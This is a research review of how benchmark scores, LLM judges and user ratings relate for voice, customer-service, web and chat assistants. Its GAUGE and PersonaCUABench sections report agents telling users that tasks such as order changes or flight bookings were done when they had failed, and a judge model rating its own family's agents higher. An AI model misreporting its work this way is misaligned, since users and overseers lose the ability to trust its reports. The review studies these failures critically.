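These weights have the same weakness as those from PARADISE, because nobody varied naturalness while holding everything else constant. Each participant also gave all five ratings on the same page, and someone in a good mood may have given higher ratings on everything. Because the calculation pools seven assistants, it mixes differences between assistants with differences between conversations.

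### How much of the problem was one voice?

Some of the complaints about robotic speech probably concern GPT-4o-mini-tts rather than the models behind it. *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* (Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues, 2026) compared it with systems from Cartesia, Deepgram, ElevenLabs, Google and Rime. Listeners heard two voices speak the same line from a service call. Half the listeners chose the voice that sounded more like a real person, and the other half chose the one they would prefer to talk to. GPT-4o-mini-tts came last on both questions. A developer could replace it without changing the language model. But 39.8% of the dissatisfied users of GPT-4o-audio, which has its own voice, also complained of robotic speech, so GPT-4o-mini-tts cannot explain all the complaints.

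Some of the other systems ranked differently on the two questions. Rime's chance of beating an average system was 68% when listeners judged which voice was more human, but 49% when they judged whom they would rather talk to. Google's chance was 33% on the first question and 49% on the second. In a second experiment, listeners compared each system with a recording of the actor who originally spoke the line. They found the synthetic voice more human in only 19% of trials but preferred it in 36%, so they evidently did not always prefer the voice that sounded more human.

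Girard and colleagues found that UTMOS, which provides five of the 40 scores in the HUMANS benchmark, did not reliably predict which voice listeners preferred. The clip with the higher UTMOS score was less likely to sound human to listeners, and the human actors scored below every synthetic system. The study used short clips over a simulated phone line, so UTMOS may do better elsewhere. But if it behaved similarly in HUMANS, an eighth of the benchmark score was a poor measure of which voices people like.

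### Delay in speech and in text

In HUMANS, 23.0% of dissatisfied comments mentioned slow replies. The software waited for two seconds of silence before treating the user's turn as finished, so every assistant replied more slowly than people usually do in conversation, where the gap between turns averages less than a second. GPT-4o-audio had the most complaints about delay (38.6%) and the highest satisfaction score (4.98). Gan and colleagues infer that users tolerate delay in return for quality. However, a faster GPT-4o-audio might have scored higher, and users who liked everything else about it may have had little but the delay to mention.

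Experiments that vary only the delay give better evidence. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues, 2025), 54 people talked to nine characters in virtual reality, including a shop clerk and a hotel receptionist. All the characters ran on Llama 3.1 8B, but they replied after 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds. When a character just stood and waited, participants found it less engaging and less competent at 6.5 seconds than at 1.5, and were less willing to talk to it again. Of the 54 participants, 31 chose a favourite character that had replied after 1.5 seconds, compared with 18 expected by chance. A thinking gesture with a phrase such as "Hmm, let's see" made the longer waits feel shorter but did not significantly improve the other ratings.

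In text, by contrast, a delay can improve users' ratings of the replies. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, had 240 people do writing or advice tasks with GPT-4o, whose replies began after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. Those who waited 2 seconds rated the replies as less thoughtful (5.76 out of 7) than those who waited 9 or 20 seconds (6.09 and 6.11). The 2-second group also rated the replies as less useful than the 9-second group did. Of the 140 participants who noticed a delay, 43 took it as a sign that the assistant was thinking or processing.

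Speech may not be the only reason the two experiments differed. Each participant in the virtual reality study experienced all three delays and could compare them, while each participant in the text study experienced only one. But in both studies, the delay changed how people judged the assistant, even though the underlying model was the same at every speed.

### Reweighting the benchmark

If the benchmark average gives too much weight to ranking pronunciation and too little to calling functions, different weights might predict satisfaction better. Gan and colleagues estimated new weights by *ridge regression*, which gives each benchmark item its own weight and penalises large weights. They first shortened the benchmark by grouping similar items and keeping one from each group. Fifty items were enough to predict the full benchmark scores of models not used to choose the items, with a correlation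 of 0.93. The regression worked best with 100 items, whose reweighted scores correlated with user satisfaction at 0.978.

That figure is much too high. The researchers fitted the weights to six assistants, then calculated the correlation between predicted and actual satisfaction across all seven. They repeated this with each assistant left out in turn and averaged the results. In every round, six of the seven predictions were for assistants whose ratings the regression had already used. With 100 adjustable weights, a regression can match six numbers closely even if the weights are meaningless. Gan and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure inflates the correlation and that the result is not directly comparable with 0.85.

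Their appendix has a fairer test. They fitted the weights to five assistants and predicted users' preference between the remaining two, repeating this for all 21 possible pairs. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Items | Pairs in the right order, original scores | Pairs in the right order, reweighted scores |
|---|---|---|
| Full benchmark | 81.0% | 85.7% |
| 100 selected items | 82.8% | 88.3% |
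| 200 random items | 84.6% | 80.0% |

For the full benchmark, reweighting raised the number of correct pairs from 17 to 18. The gain was only slightly larger for the 100 selected items, and reweighting made the predictions worse for random items. The pairs are also not independent tests, because each assistant appears in six of them. The two remaining assistants were not entirely new either, because their benchmark results, though not their user ratings, had been used to select the 100 items. Reweighting may improve predictions a little, but seven assistants are too few to tell.

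### TalkArena: spoken questions, written answers

An earlier study from an overlapping group found even less agreement between benchmarks and users. For *Mind the Gap! Static and Interactive Evaluations of Large Audio Models*, Li, Held and colleagues (2025) set up TalkArena, a website where people speak a request, read answers from two unnamed systems and pick the better one. They paid 484 people for 7,500 votes and ranked six systems with a Bradley–Terry model, which turns pairwise votes into one strength score per system. Five were audio models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Qwen2-Audio, DiVA and Typhoon 1.5), and the sixth was a simple chain in which Whisper transcribed the request and Llama 3 8B answered it.

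The chain won in the live conversations, even though GPT-4o had come first on more kinds of benchmark task than any other model and, on each kind, at least one audio model had beaten the chain. Most of the users' requests were ordinary questions, such as what a galaxy is, and a transcript contains everything an assistant needs to answer them. A benchmark that rewards hearing sarcasm or guessing an accent measures abilities these users rarely needed.

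None of the 20 benchmarks closely matched the voters' ranking of the systems. The highest Kendall correlation was 0.33. Kendall correlation is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so for six systems 0.33 means that the rankings agree on 10 pairs and disagree on 5. A regression that combined several benchmarks to predict the votes had an R² of 0.30. The benchmark with the strongest positive association in that regression tested whether models could guess the speaker's age, and every model did worse than chance on it. Skill at guessing ages is very unlikely to have influenced the votes, so the association is probably accidental. The weights on items in HUMANS may reflect similar accidental associations.

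These results are consistent with the 0.85 correlation in HUMANS. An average over 40 tasks is steadier than a single benchmark, and individual votes are harder to predict than average ratings. TalkArena also included only the strongest models its researchers had tested, and similar models are harder to rank with benchmarks. The HUMANS correlation likewise falls when Ultravox is excluded.

The two groups of users seem to have wanted different replies. When Li and colleagues read 100 of the voters' explanations, the most common reason was the level of detail (31%), and voters generally preferred specific, in-depth answers. Accuracy came up in 11%. In HUMANS, people complained of too much detail, probably because listeners can't skim a long answer as readers can. This difference may have put GPT-4o at a disadvantage in TalkArena, because its developers had tuned it for spoken replies. Typhoon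 and Qwen2-Audio lost votes because they sometimes answered English speakers in Thai or Chinese.

Newer voice models can still have this problem. *Voice Showdown* (Gosai, Gu and colleagues, 2026) collected blind votes on 11 models during real conversations in more than 60 languages. It found that GPT Realtime 1.5 frequently answered in the wrong language after misunderstanding short, noisy requests. Speech recognition was a minor complaint in HUMANS, but all its participants were native English speakers.

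## Customer-service and computer-use agents: satisfied users and failed tasks

In HUMANS, participants who asked an assistant to act in an app could see on screen which steps it had completed, but someone who asks an online shop's chat agent to change an order usually has to rely on what the agent says. In one test, a simulated customer wanted all his pending T-shirt orders changed to purple, size S, V-neck, polyester. The agent verified his identity, listed the options and reported that it had made both changes. Three people who read the conversation rated it 5.5 out of 7 on average. But the agent had left one pending order unchanged, so a real customer would have received the wrong T-shirt.

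Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) use this conversation in *GAUGE* to show how far satisfaction and success can diverge. The three Amazon researchers examined a common way of choosing which version of an agent to release. One language model plays the customers, another (an LLM judge) scores the transcripts, and the developer releases the version with the higher score. They compared these scores and human ratings with an automatic check of whether the agent had done what the customer asked.

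### The tasks and the outcome check

The tasks came from τ²-bench (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), which includes a retail shop with 50 products and 1,000 orders, and an airline with 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent has about a dozen tools for looking up and changing records. It must follow a written policy that requires it, for instance, to get the customer's explicit confirmation before changing anything. A language model plays the customer, using private instructions that contain the customer's goal and facts such as an order number.

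When the conversation ends, software checks whether the database exactly matches the one a correct solution would have produced. In the T-shirt conversation, the agent scored 0 even though 12 of its 13 tool calls were correct. Some tasks also require the agent to tell the customer something, such as the balance on a gift card. The agent's tone doesn't affect the score. If the policy forbids a refund, the correct final database is one without the refund, so the agent succeeds only if it refuses.

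### Three readers and 150 conversations

Bodhwani and colleagues had three people read 150 of these conversations, 85 from the shop and 65 from the airline, and rate them from 1 to 7. The readers saw only the messages between the customer and the agent. Their ratings agreed well, and the combined rating was 5 or higher for 40 conversations.

| Readers' rating | Failed | Succeeded | Share that failed |
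|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or higher | 23 | 17 | 57.5% |
| Below 5 | 63 | 47 | 57.3% |
| All conversations | 86 | 64 | 57.3% |

The 57.5% failure rate among the conversations that readers rated highly is about the same as the rate for all conversations, shown in the last row. A random sample of 40 conversations would contain about 23 failures on average, the same number as the readers' favourites. Readers' satisfaction therefore did not help predict whether the agent had done the job.

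Bodhwani and colleagues also compare the 57.5% with a limit of 20%, which they treat as the maximum a sound release test should let through. This comparison adds little, because even a random selection of conversations from this sample would exceed that limit.

With only 40 satisfied conversations, the 57.5% could be off by about 15 percentage points in either direction. The result is similar across the full range of ratings for all 150 conversations, where satisfaction and success correlated at −0.147. When one successful and one failed conversation are picked at random, the probability that the readers preferred the successful one is 44%, slightly below the 50% expected by chance. The readers also rated respect, clarity, helpfulness and whether they would return, and none of these correlated with success by more than 0.17 in either direction.

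### Judges that see the records

The researchers then gave the transcripts to language models, mainly Claude Opus 4.8, under two sets of instructions. In one, the model played an ordinary shopper who saw only the conversation and rated how it felt. In the other, it played a supervisor who also saw the tool calls and the customer's goal, and had to put policy and results ahead of politeness. The models scored the 150 conversations the people had read and about 3,700 conversations with 25 agents.

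| Rater | Conversations | Failures among those rated satisfactory | Failures in the whole sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people | 150 | 57.5% | 57.3% |
| Model as shopper | 150 | 59.5% | 57.3% |
| Model as supervisor | 150 | 47.6% | 57.3% |
| Model as shopper | 3,700 | 32.7% | 40.2% |
| Model as supervisor | 3,700 | 20.0% | 40.2% |

The supervisor's approval halved the risk of failure in the larger sample but lowered it by only a sixth in the smaller one, so part of the difference between 57.5% and 20.0% comes from the samples. When the model rated as a shopper, its ratings matched the human ratings well, with a correlation of 0.85, but they also missed failed tasks, as the human ratings had. A developer who checked this judge against people would have found it excellent despite that flaw.

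Bodhwani and colleagues conclude that a judge's reliability depends on the evidence it has rather than its capability. The T-shirt case complicates this conclusion, because the supervisor could see every tool call and still gave the agent 7 out of 7. The two sets of instructions also differed in what they told the model to value, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of better evidence from the effect of being told to look for results.

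*GAUGE* reports that 24.1% of retail conversations and 62.1% of airline conversations rated satisfactory had failed. The airline ratings came from the model playing a shopper, and the retail ratings apparently did too, so neither figure describes the human readers. On another benchmark, people rated conversations with mathematics tutors, and 12 of the 31 conversations they rated at least 8 out of 10 (38.7%) had ended in a wrong answer. These three rates can show whether satisfaction was informative only when compared with the failure rate of all conversations in the same domain.

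One retail experiment allows a comparison between the failure rate in satisfied conversations and the overall rate. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 playing the shoppers, agents failed in 68% of 216 conversations, but in 52.9% of those it rated satisfactory. With GPT-5.4 playing the shoppers, the figures were 79% and 69.8%. The researchers present this experiment as further evidence of the gap between satisfaction and success, since both rates for satisfied conversations are far above 20%. However, satisfaction was still a weak sign of success, because agents failed less often in satisfied conversations than overall.

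### Ranking 25 agents

The 25 agents ran on 13 models from six companies: Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V3.2, two Qwen3 models, three Mistral models and two Llama models. Most of the models ran at two temperature settings, which control how random the wording is. The agents' ranking by average supervisor score correlated at 0.94 with their ranking by the outcome check.

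This figure is for the judge that saw the records. *GAUGE* does not report a similar correlation for satisfaction across the 25 agents, but its appendix lists each agent's average rating from the model playing a shopper. Those averages correlate with the outcome check at about 0.84. This kind of satisfaction rating therefore predicted a model's overall success fairly well, even though it was a poor guide to success in individual conversations, presumably because the stronger models both wrote better messages and completed more tasks. Some agents depart considerably from this pattern.

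| Agent | Tasks completed | Satisfaction (model as shopper, 1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84% | 5.97 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77% | 5.56 |
| Qwen3-32B, higher temperature | 37% | 5.60 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 2.71 |

Qwen3-32B completed less than half as many tasks as GPT-5.4, but the simulated shopper rated it slightly higher. The shopper rated Llama 3.3 70B far lower than Qwen3-32B, though the two completed a similar number of tasks.

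A developer usually has to choose between two versions that are similarly good, and rarely between agents as different as Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B. Of the 300 possible pairs of agents, 87 differed by less than 10 percentage points in the share of tasks completed. The supervisor preferred the less successful agent in 31% of these close pairs, where guessing would give 50%, and in 0.9% of the other pairs. The shopper was wrong about as often on the close pairs (29.9%) but much more often on the others (10.4%).

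Some of the 31% may come from errors in the outcome check. For most agents, the completion rate has a standard error of 3 or 4 points, so the difference between two agents has a standard error of about 5. If one agent completes 80% of its tasks and another 77%, a second run could easily reverse the order. The supervisor also seems to have favoured agents from its own model family. Relative to GPT-5.5's ratings in the same role, Claude Opus 4.8's ratings were 0.75 points higher for Claude agents than for other agents.

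### Doubts about the human ratings

The 150 conversations that people read came from 12 configurations of a single model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rather than from these 25 agents. The researchers had deliberately weakened four of the 12. For example, one could write only very short messages, and another had to stop after six steps. This is one reason 57.3% of the conversations had failed. The researchers also stratified the sample by choosing fixed numbers of conversations of different kinds, so neither failure rate estimates how often such agents fail in use.

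The readers noticed most of the damage. Three of the crippled configurations received the three lowest average ratings of the 12, between 2.69 and 3.12. The exception was the agent that stopped after six steps, which completed none of its tasks but averaged 4.64, the second-highest rating, because the messages it did send were helpful. Across the 12 configurations, the rank correlation between the readers' average ratings and the completion rates is about 0.3. This estimate is very uncertain because there are so few configurations, with only about a dozen conversations for each.

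The crippled agents almost always failed, and their ratings averaged 3.35, against 4.17 for the others. That alone would produce a positive correlation between satisfaction and success, yet the correlation over all 150 conversations was slightly negative. The readers must therefore have rated failures somewhat higher than successes among the eight configurations that worked normally.

Refusals could explain this. An agent that correctly tells a customer that the policy rules out a refund passes the check but annoys the customer, while an agent that wrongly grants the refund fails the check but pleases the customer. This is a guess, because Bodhwani and colleagues do not separate refusals from other successes. If it is right, some of the divergence comes from a conflict between what the customer wants and what the company allows, and the customer's rating accurately reflects whether they got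 what they wanted.

The readers were also not customers. They were told to rate "the feeling of being served, not the mechanics", and warned that an agent can feel great without solving the problem. With those instructions and no view of the database, they had little chance of noticing that the agent had failed to change an order. Real customers would find out when the parcel arrived, and might then give a very different rating. The panel shows that a conversation can read well whether or not the agent has done the work.

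People who take part in the conversation do not seem to do much better. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customers in 165 tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, and rate the agent afterwards. The automatic score was largely unrelated to the quality participants perceived. Unlike the automatic score, their questionnaire distinguished tasks that the agent had failed from tasks that the policy prevented. However, the participants were paid to act out a scenario and did not need the tasks done for themselves.

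### Doubts about the failures

The outcome check can also be wrong. *MAD-OPD* (2026), which used τ²-bench to test other models, notes that the benchmark's latest release includes more than 75 fixes to airline and retail tasks. Older releases may therefore count some correct outcomes as failures.

In other cases the simulated customer causes the failure. Barres and colleagues found errors by the customer in 40% of retail conversations, and errors they considered critical in 12%. If the customer leaves out a detail from its instructions, such as an extra suitcase, the agent can fail without making a mistake. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that an agent's success rate on the retail tasks varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Compared with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, simulated customers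 made agents look worse on the hardest tasks and better on moderately difficult ones.

Errors of this kind would weaken any measured relationship between satisfaction and success. If the reader was pleased and the check wrongly marked the task as failed, the case would count as a satisfied customer with a failed task. Such errors are unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the supervisor's scores predicted the same outcomes fairly well, which would not have been possible if the outcomes had been mostly noise.

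### Comparisons that hold one measure still

Kim, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *PIPA* (a study later retitled AURA), also used the τ-bench shop and airline, but chose pairs of agents that were equal on one measure and different on the other. Their PIPA score is the average of five scores between 0 and 1:

- whether the agent's internal steps match the customer's requests;
- whether it calls its tools efficiently, without failed attempts;
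- whether the information it presents is what the customer asked for;
- whether it follows the policy;
- whether it completes the task.

Tool efficiency is (calls − failed calls) / (calls + failed calls), so an agent that makes 10 calls and fails on 2 scores 8/12, or 0.67. The outcome check determines completion, and Llama 3.3 70B judges the other three.

Sixteen people, all at graduate level, read pairs of conversations along with the customer's goal and chose the conversation they found more satisfactory. Each person judged three pairs per domain.

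| Domain | Agents | Tasks completed | PIPA score | Readers preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GPT-4o-mini | 26% | 0.64 | GPT-4o-mini |
| Airline | Mistral Large | 26% | 0.56 | |
| Retail | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15% | 0.64 | |
| Retail | Llama 3.3 70B | 36% | 0.64 | Llama 3.3 70B |

Both preferences were statistically significant after the researchers excluded "no preference" judgements. People favoured the agent that handled the conversation better when completion was equal, and the one that completed more tasks when the PIPA score was equal. Because completion is part of the PIPA score, Llama 3.3 70B must have done slightly worse than Gemini 1.5 Flash on the other four parts, averaging 0.72 against 0.76. Readers still preferred it, and the reasons they gave most often were conciseness and successful completion.

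This result is more encouraging for task completion than the one from *GAUGE*, perhaps partly because the readers knew the goal. A reader who knows that the customer wanted two changes can notice that the agent mentions only one. The evidence is limited, though. Each result rests on 48 judgements by the same 16 people and compares only two models, which also differed in other ways. The completion rates describe each model's overall performance, so a reader who preferred Llama 3.3 70B may have been reading a conversation in which it failed.

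### Cooking and DIY on Alexa

When users carry out the task themselves, they know how far they have got. *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (Ferreira, Tavares and colleagues, 2026) studied TWIZ-v2, an assistant that guided Alexa users in the United States through recipes and household repairs with a mix of prepared text and answers from a language model. Over 12 months, people using it for their own purposes had about 30,000 conversations long enough to analyse, and they rated over 5,000 of them from 1 to 5.

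Users who completed a task gave an average rating of 4.17, compared with 3.84 for everyone who started one and 3.05 for those who never started one. Satisfaction and completion were related here, but not closely. Of the 39 features that Ferreira and colleagues examined, progress through the task correlated most strongly with ratings, and that correlation was only 0.26.

Completion here means reaching the last step of the instructions. Nobody checked whether the cake rose or the tap stopped dripping. It is also unclear whether completion caused satisfaction. Users who disliked the assistant probably left early, so satisfaction may have led to completion as much as the reverse. Many of those who never started a task may have been unable to find the recipe they wanted, or may only have been browsing. The ratings are therefore weaker evidence than an experiment would be that success pleases people,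 and they do not contradict *GAUGE*, whose readers could not see what had happened.

In the same study, Ferreira and colleagues had three annotators read 100 of the conversations and rate them from the user's point of view. The annotators' ratings correlated at 0.70 with one another, but at only 0.24 with the users' own ratings. The good agreement among the three readers in *GAUGE* therefore does not show that customers would have agreed with them.

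### Agents that report success when they have failed

The T-shirt agent said it had finished when it had not. Li and colleagues looked for such false reports in PersonaCUABench, their October 2026 test of agents that operate websites. They examined the 1,230 runs in which an agent did worse on a request in a simulated user's words than on the same request in the benchmark's original wording. A language model, GPT-5.6-terra, compared the agent's final reply with what had happened. In one case, Gemini 3.8 Flash tried to book a flight for the wrong year, the passenger form failed, and the agent told the user it had arranged the checkout.

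| Model | False reports, information tasks | False reports, action tasks | Failed actions the user judged done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 24% | 6% | 58% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 12% | 14% | 48% |
| Grok 4.6 | 36% | 17% | 64% |
| Kimi K3 | 49% | 22% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 60% | 28% | 59% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 43% | 32% | 58% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 60% | 33% | 42% |
| MiniMax M3 | 58% | 38% | 54% |
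| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 54% | 39% | 68% |
| All nine | 45% | 26% | 56% |

The last two columns show no tendency for users to miss more failures when a model misreports more often. Grok 4.6 misreported much less than Muse Glimmer 30B, but users judged many more of its failed actions to be done.

In the action tasks, simulated users gave higher ratings after a false report than after an accurate one, probably because many of the agents that claimed success had come closer to achieving it. Excluding cases in which the agent had stopped because the user told it to, ratings averaged 3.47 out of 5 after a false report and 3.13 after an accurate one. Users judged the task done in 55% of cases with a false report and 41% of those with an accurate one. When the same users then saw what had changed on the site, the gap in ratings was almost as large, at 2.63 against 2.31. If the false report had caused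 the higher ratings, exposing it should have removed most of the gap.

Overall, ratings matched the outcome better after the user had seen the site. In a random pair of one successful and one failed action, the successful one had a 62% chance of being rated higher when the agent reported back, and a 76% chance after the user had seen the result. The second figure is somewhat misleading because some agents received low ratings for following the user's instructions. In 138 runs, the user had asked for a draft or a chance to review, and the agent stopped there. The average rating for these runs fell from 3.69 to 1.86 after the check because the simulated user still had the original instruction, which called for the final step.

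Among fully completed requests, 25.9% of the rephrased ones still received a rating of 3 or lower, compared with 9.5% of those with the original wording. A poor answer could also get a high partial score. One user asked for a simple dinner from a supermarket's buy-one-get-one offers, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash suggested pork chops or steak with bacon or sausage. The answer met three of the four requirements, but the user rated it 2 out of 5 and complained about being given a list of options.

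As in *GAUGE*, completion and satisfaction diverge mostly at the level of individual conversations. Averages for the nine models correlate at above 0.9 on both the original and the rephrased requests. On the rephrased requests, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra ranked in the middle on both measures, despite their relative honesty about failure.

The language model that played the users rated inconsistently. As the older user in section 1, it gave MiniMax M3 five out of five for stopping before sending a freelancer an offer, but gave DeepSeek V4.1 Flash only two for doing the same. When two people rated a sample of the runs, each matched the simulated user's rating exactly only about 37% of the time, but came within one point nearly 80% of the time. The simulated customers in Zhou and colleagues' study rated the agent higher than people did, with GPT-5.1 overrating it by 18% of the scale.

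## A consumer chat assistant: what likes and dislikes reveal

Users of Yuanbao, Tencent's consumer chat assistant in China, bring their own requests and can like or dislike the replies, whereas the people who rated customer-service conversations in *GAUGE* did not need the service themselves. *UXBench*, which researchers at Tencent and Hong Kong Polytechnic University released in June 2026, uses logs of Yuanbao conversations to estimate how satisfied such users would be with other models. The project page lists 38,331 conversations with a dislike and 33,253 with a like, from which the researchers kept 7,400 test cases. All the users had joined a programme that lets Tencent use their logs for research.

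### From clicks to labels

The researchers looked for six signs of dissatisfaction in a sample of 40,000 sessions.

| Sign | What the software looks for | Times found |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | A message almost identical to the previous request | 10,337 |
| Rephrase | A reworded version of the previous request | 4,773 |
| Skim | A new message that arrives too soon for the user to have read the reply | 756 |
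| Complaint | Set phrases that express dissatisfaction | 199 |
| Dismissal | Set phrases that brush the reply aside | 187 |
| Dislike | A press of the button | 65 |

Dislikes therefore occurred in 0.16% of sessions. The Google developers studied by Nam and colleagues rated replies in about 2% of their conversations, including likes. At Yuanbao's rate, collecting 38,331 dislikes would take about 24 million sessions.

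The other signs are far more common but harder to interpret. The software records a skim if the user's next message arrives within 0.15 seconds per character of the reply, up to a maximum of 30 seconds. Any reply longer than 200 characters reaches that maximum, and the disliked replies in the benchmark averaged 836. A user who finds their train's departure time in the first line and immediately asks about the return journey would match this rule. A language model checks each match, but it has no data on what the user read. Repeats are also ambiguous, since someone who sends the same request twice may just want a second version of a poem.

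Developers used such signs before chat products existed. *A scalable framework for learning from implicit user feedback* (2020), on voice assistants, added signs from the assistant's side, such as slow responses and replies like "I don't know that one." *Beyond Fluent Responses* (2026) compared users' messages with the users' own reports of dissatisfaction. The messages contained useful cues, but users did not always state their dissatisfaction, and the cues varied between languages. Software can also misread the messages. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini sort users' messages into positive, negative and no feedback, it was right 55.4% of the time.

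A long conversation does not show that the user is happy. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) reports that optimising a chatbot's replies for longer conversations improved annotators' overall ratings but also produced more controversial and unfriendly messages.

These ambiguities have a limited effect on *UXBench* because its main tests and the model that scores them rely on the buttons. However, this means the benchmark reflects the few people who press them. *UXBench Pro*, the same team's follow-up from October 2026, gives some reason to think that these people want different things from other users. Assistants wrote some replies with a short profile of the user and some without. A reward model, trained on feedback to predict what people will approve of, scored the replies written with the profile higher in 62.8% of comparisons for users who often press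 both buttons, but in only 39.5% for those who almost never press either. These results are predictions, and there are few reactions from the second group to check them against.

### Three tests

In the first test, a model reads a conversation and predicts whether the user liked or disliked the last reply. The test includes 1,000 liked replies and 1,000 disliked ones. Three people with experience in customer-service call centres tried 50 cases each and got between 66% and 74% right, so the conversation reveals a fair amount about the user's reaction but far from everything.

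The second test uses 4,900 requests for which Yuanbao's original reply received a dislike. Each model writes a new reply, and a reward model scores it from 0 to 1. A score of at least 0.5 counts as good. Yuanbao's users never saw the new replies, so the result is the share that the reward model predicts would have pleased them.

The third test uses 500 conversations in which the user had complained. The model writes the next reply, and the same reward model determines whether the reply repairs the situation. Poor replies at this point are damaging. In a sample of 2,000 complaints, over 83% of conversations ended immediately after one.

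### Results for 26 models

The researchers tested four Gemini models, five GPT-5 models, four Claude models, four DeepSeek models, three Doubao models, two GLM models, two Kimi models, Qwen3.6-Plus and Hunyuan 3 Preview. These are some of the results.

| Model | Likes and dislikes predicted correctly | New replies predicted to please | Complaints predicted to be repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.4% | 57.1% | 9.2% |
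| GLM-5.1 | 68.5% | 56.6% | 11.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.8% | 50.8% | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.5% | 49.7% | 11.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75.3% | 44.5% | 12.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72.0% | 44.3% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.2% | 41.2% | 9.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72.5% | 37.1% | 7.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.0% | 30.8% | 5.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 65.2% | 24.0% | 3.6% |

Of the 26 models, GPT-5.2 was second best at predicting which replies users would like, but second worst at writing replies they liked. All the models were better at recognising likes than dislikes. DeepSeek V3 was the extreme case, recognising 99.7% of liked replies but only 11.6% of disliked ones, so a developer who used it to monitor satisfaction would miss most of the replies users disliked.

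*UXBench* does not measure correctness on these requests, so it cannot show directly whether more accurate models please users more. The researchers use release date as a rough substitute for capability. Across 16 models, the rank correlation between later release and a higher share of pleasing replies was 0.52, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.02 (practically no relationship) to 0.85 (a very strong one). Without the lightweight models, the correlation is 0.48 and no longer statistically significant. Within the same family, the newer GPT-5.2 scored 6.3 percentage points below GPT-5.1. The project page also reports a correlation of 0.31 between this ranking and unnamed rankings of general capability.

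### Long answers, accurate answers and two apologies

The buttons do not record why someone pressed them. To find likely reasons, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 describe what went wrong or right in each of the 2,000 cases in the first test. They then grouped the descriptions and had people check the groups.

| Most common failures | Share of disliked replies | Most common successes | Share of liked replies |
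|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity or redundancy | 34.3% | Accurate answering | 17.4% |
| Incomplete task | 24.8% | Depth of knowledge | 15.4% |
| Misunderstood intention | 11.5% | Comprehensive detail | 13.7% |
| Factual error | 11.0% | Problem solving | 12.6% |
| Unreliable information | 10.1% | Practical guidance | 12.1% |

Verbosity is by far the most common failure, but incomplete tasks, factual errors and unreliable information, all of which a correctness benchmark might catch, add up to 45.9%. The failures therefore don't show that users care more about length than correctness. Accuracy is also the most common success. This is reasonable evidence that Yuanbao's users value correct answers, but weaker evidence that they get them, because the accuracy category could include false answers that neither the user nor Claude recognised as false.

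Length seems to be a problem mainly when a reply is long relative to the request. Disliked replies were on average only 12% longer than liked ones (836 characters versus 748), but the requests behind the disliked replies were a third shorter. Users liked some replies for their comprehensive detail, so shortening every reply would displease some users.

Newer models may be better at fixing factual errors than at fixing verbosity. *UXBench Pro* gave seven assistants 1,000 requests that had gone badly the first time. According to its reward model, the new replies fixed 54.8% of the factual errors but only 32.8% of the cases of verbosity.

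Wording can matter even when two replies have the same content. The researchers read cases in which the reward model approved one model's reply to a request and rejected another's, and noticed that the opening sentences often differed. Suppose an assistant gives a wrong date and the user corrects it. One reply begins, "You are right. What I said earlier was inaccurate." Another begins, "Thank you for pointing that out. My previous response contained an error." Both admit the mistake, so a benchmark that checks the date would treat them alike. *UXBench* describes the first as more direct and conversational and the second as more formulaic. The difference is clearer in Chinese, where the first uses the everyday word for "you" and the second uses the polite one.

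If users do prefer the direct apology, using it would improve the reply without affecting the corrected date. But the example cannot show that they do, because the verdicts came from the reward model and the replies also differed after the first sentence. Only an experiment that changes nothing but the wording could isolate its effect. A developer may also find it hard to get the better style by asking for it. When the researchers gave Gemini 3.1 Pro four different sets of general instructions, its score on 1,000 requests hardly changed.

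After a complaint, it matters more whether the reply fixes anything. For example, a user who has asked twice for the normal weight of an 11-year-old girl probably wants a number. But across the models, only 3.6% of replies to complaints went straight to the correction, while 46.0% mainly apologised, 28.6% agreed with the user, and 14.7% explained the error.

### Can the reward model compare answers?

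The reward model is a version of Tencent's Hunyuan 3, trained on about 17,000 likes and dislikes from May 2026. The test cases date from January to March. In the first test, the reward model got 77.2% right, more than any of the 26 models. It approved 82.1% of the replies that users had liked, but also 27.6% of those they had disliked.

These error rates cannot hold in the other two tests. If they did, a model whose every reply displeased users would still score about 28%, but GPT-5 mini scored 24.0% in the second test and no model exceeded 12.8% in the third. A likely reason is that the reward model is given the whole conversation as well as the reply. It may have learned that certain requests, or users who are already annoyed, tend to lead to dislikes whatever the assistant writes. This would lower every model's score, since all the requests in the second test had produced a dislike and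 all those in the third follow a complaint. The 57.1% is therefore useful at most for ranking Gemini 3.1 Pro against other models, and is a poor guide to how many users it would have pleased.

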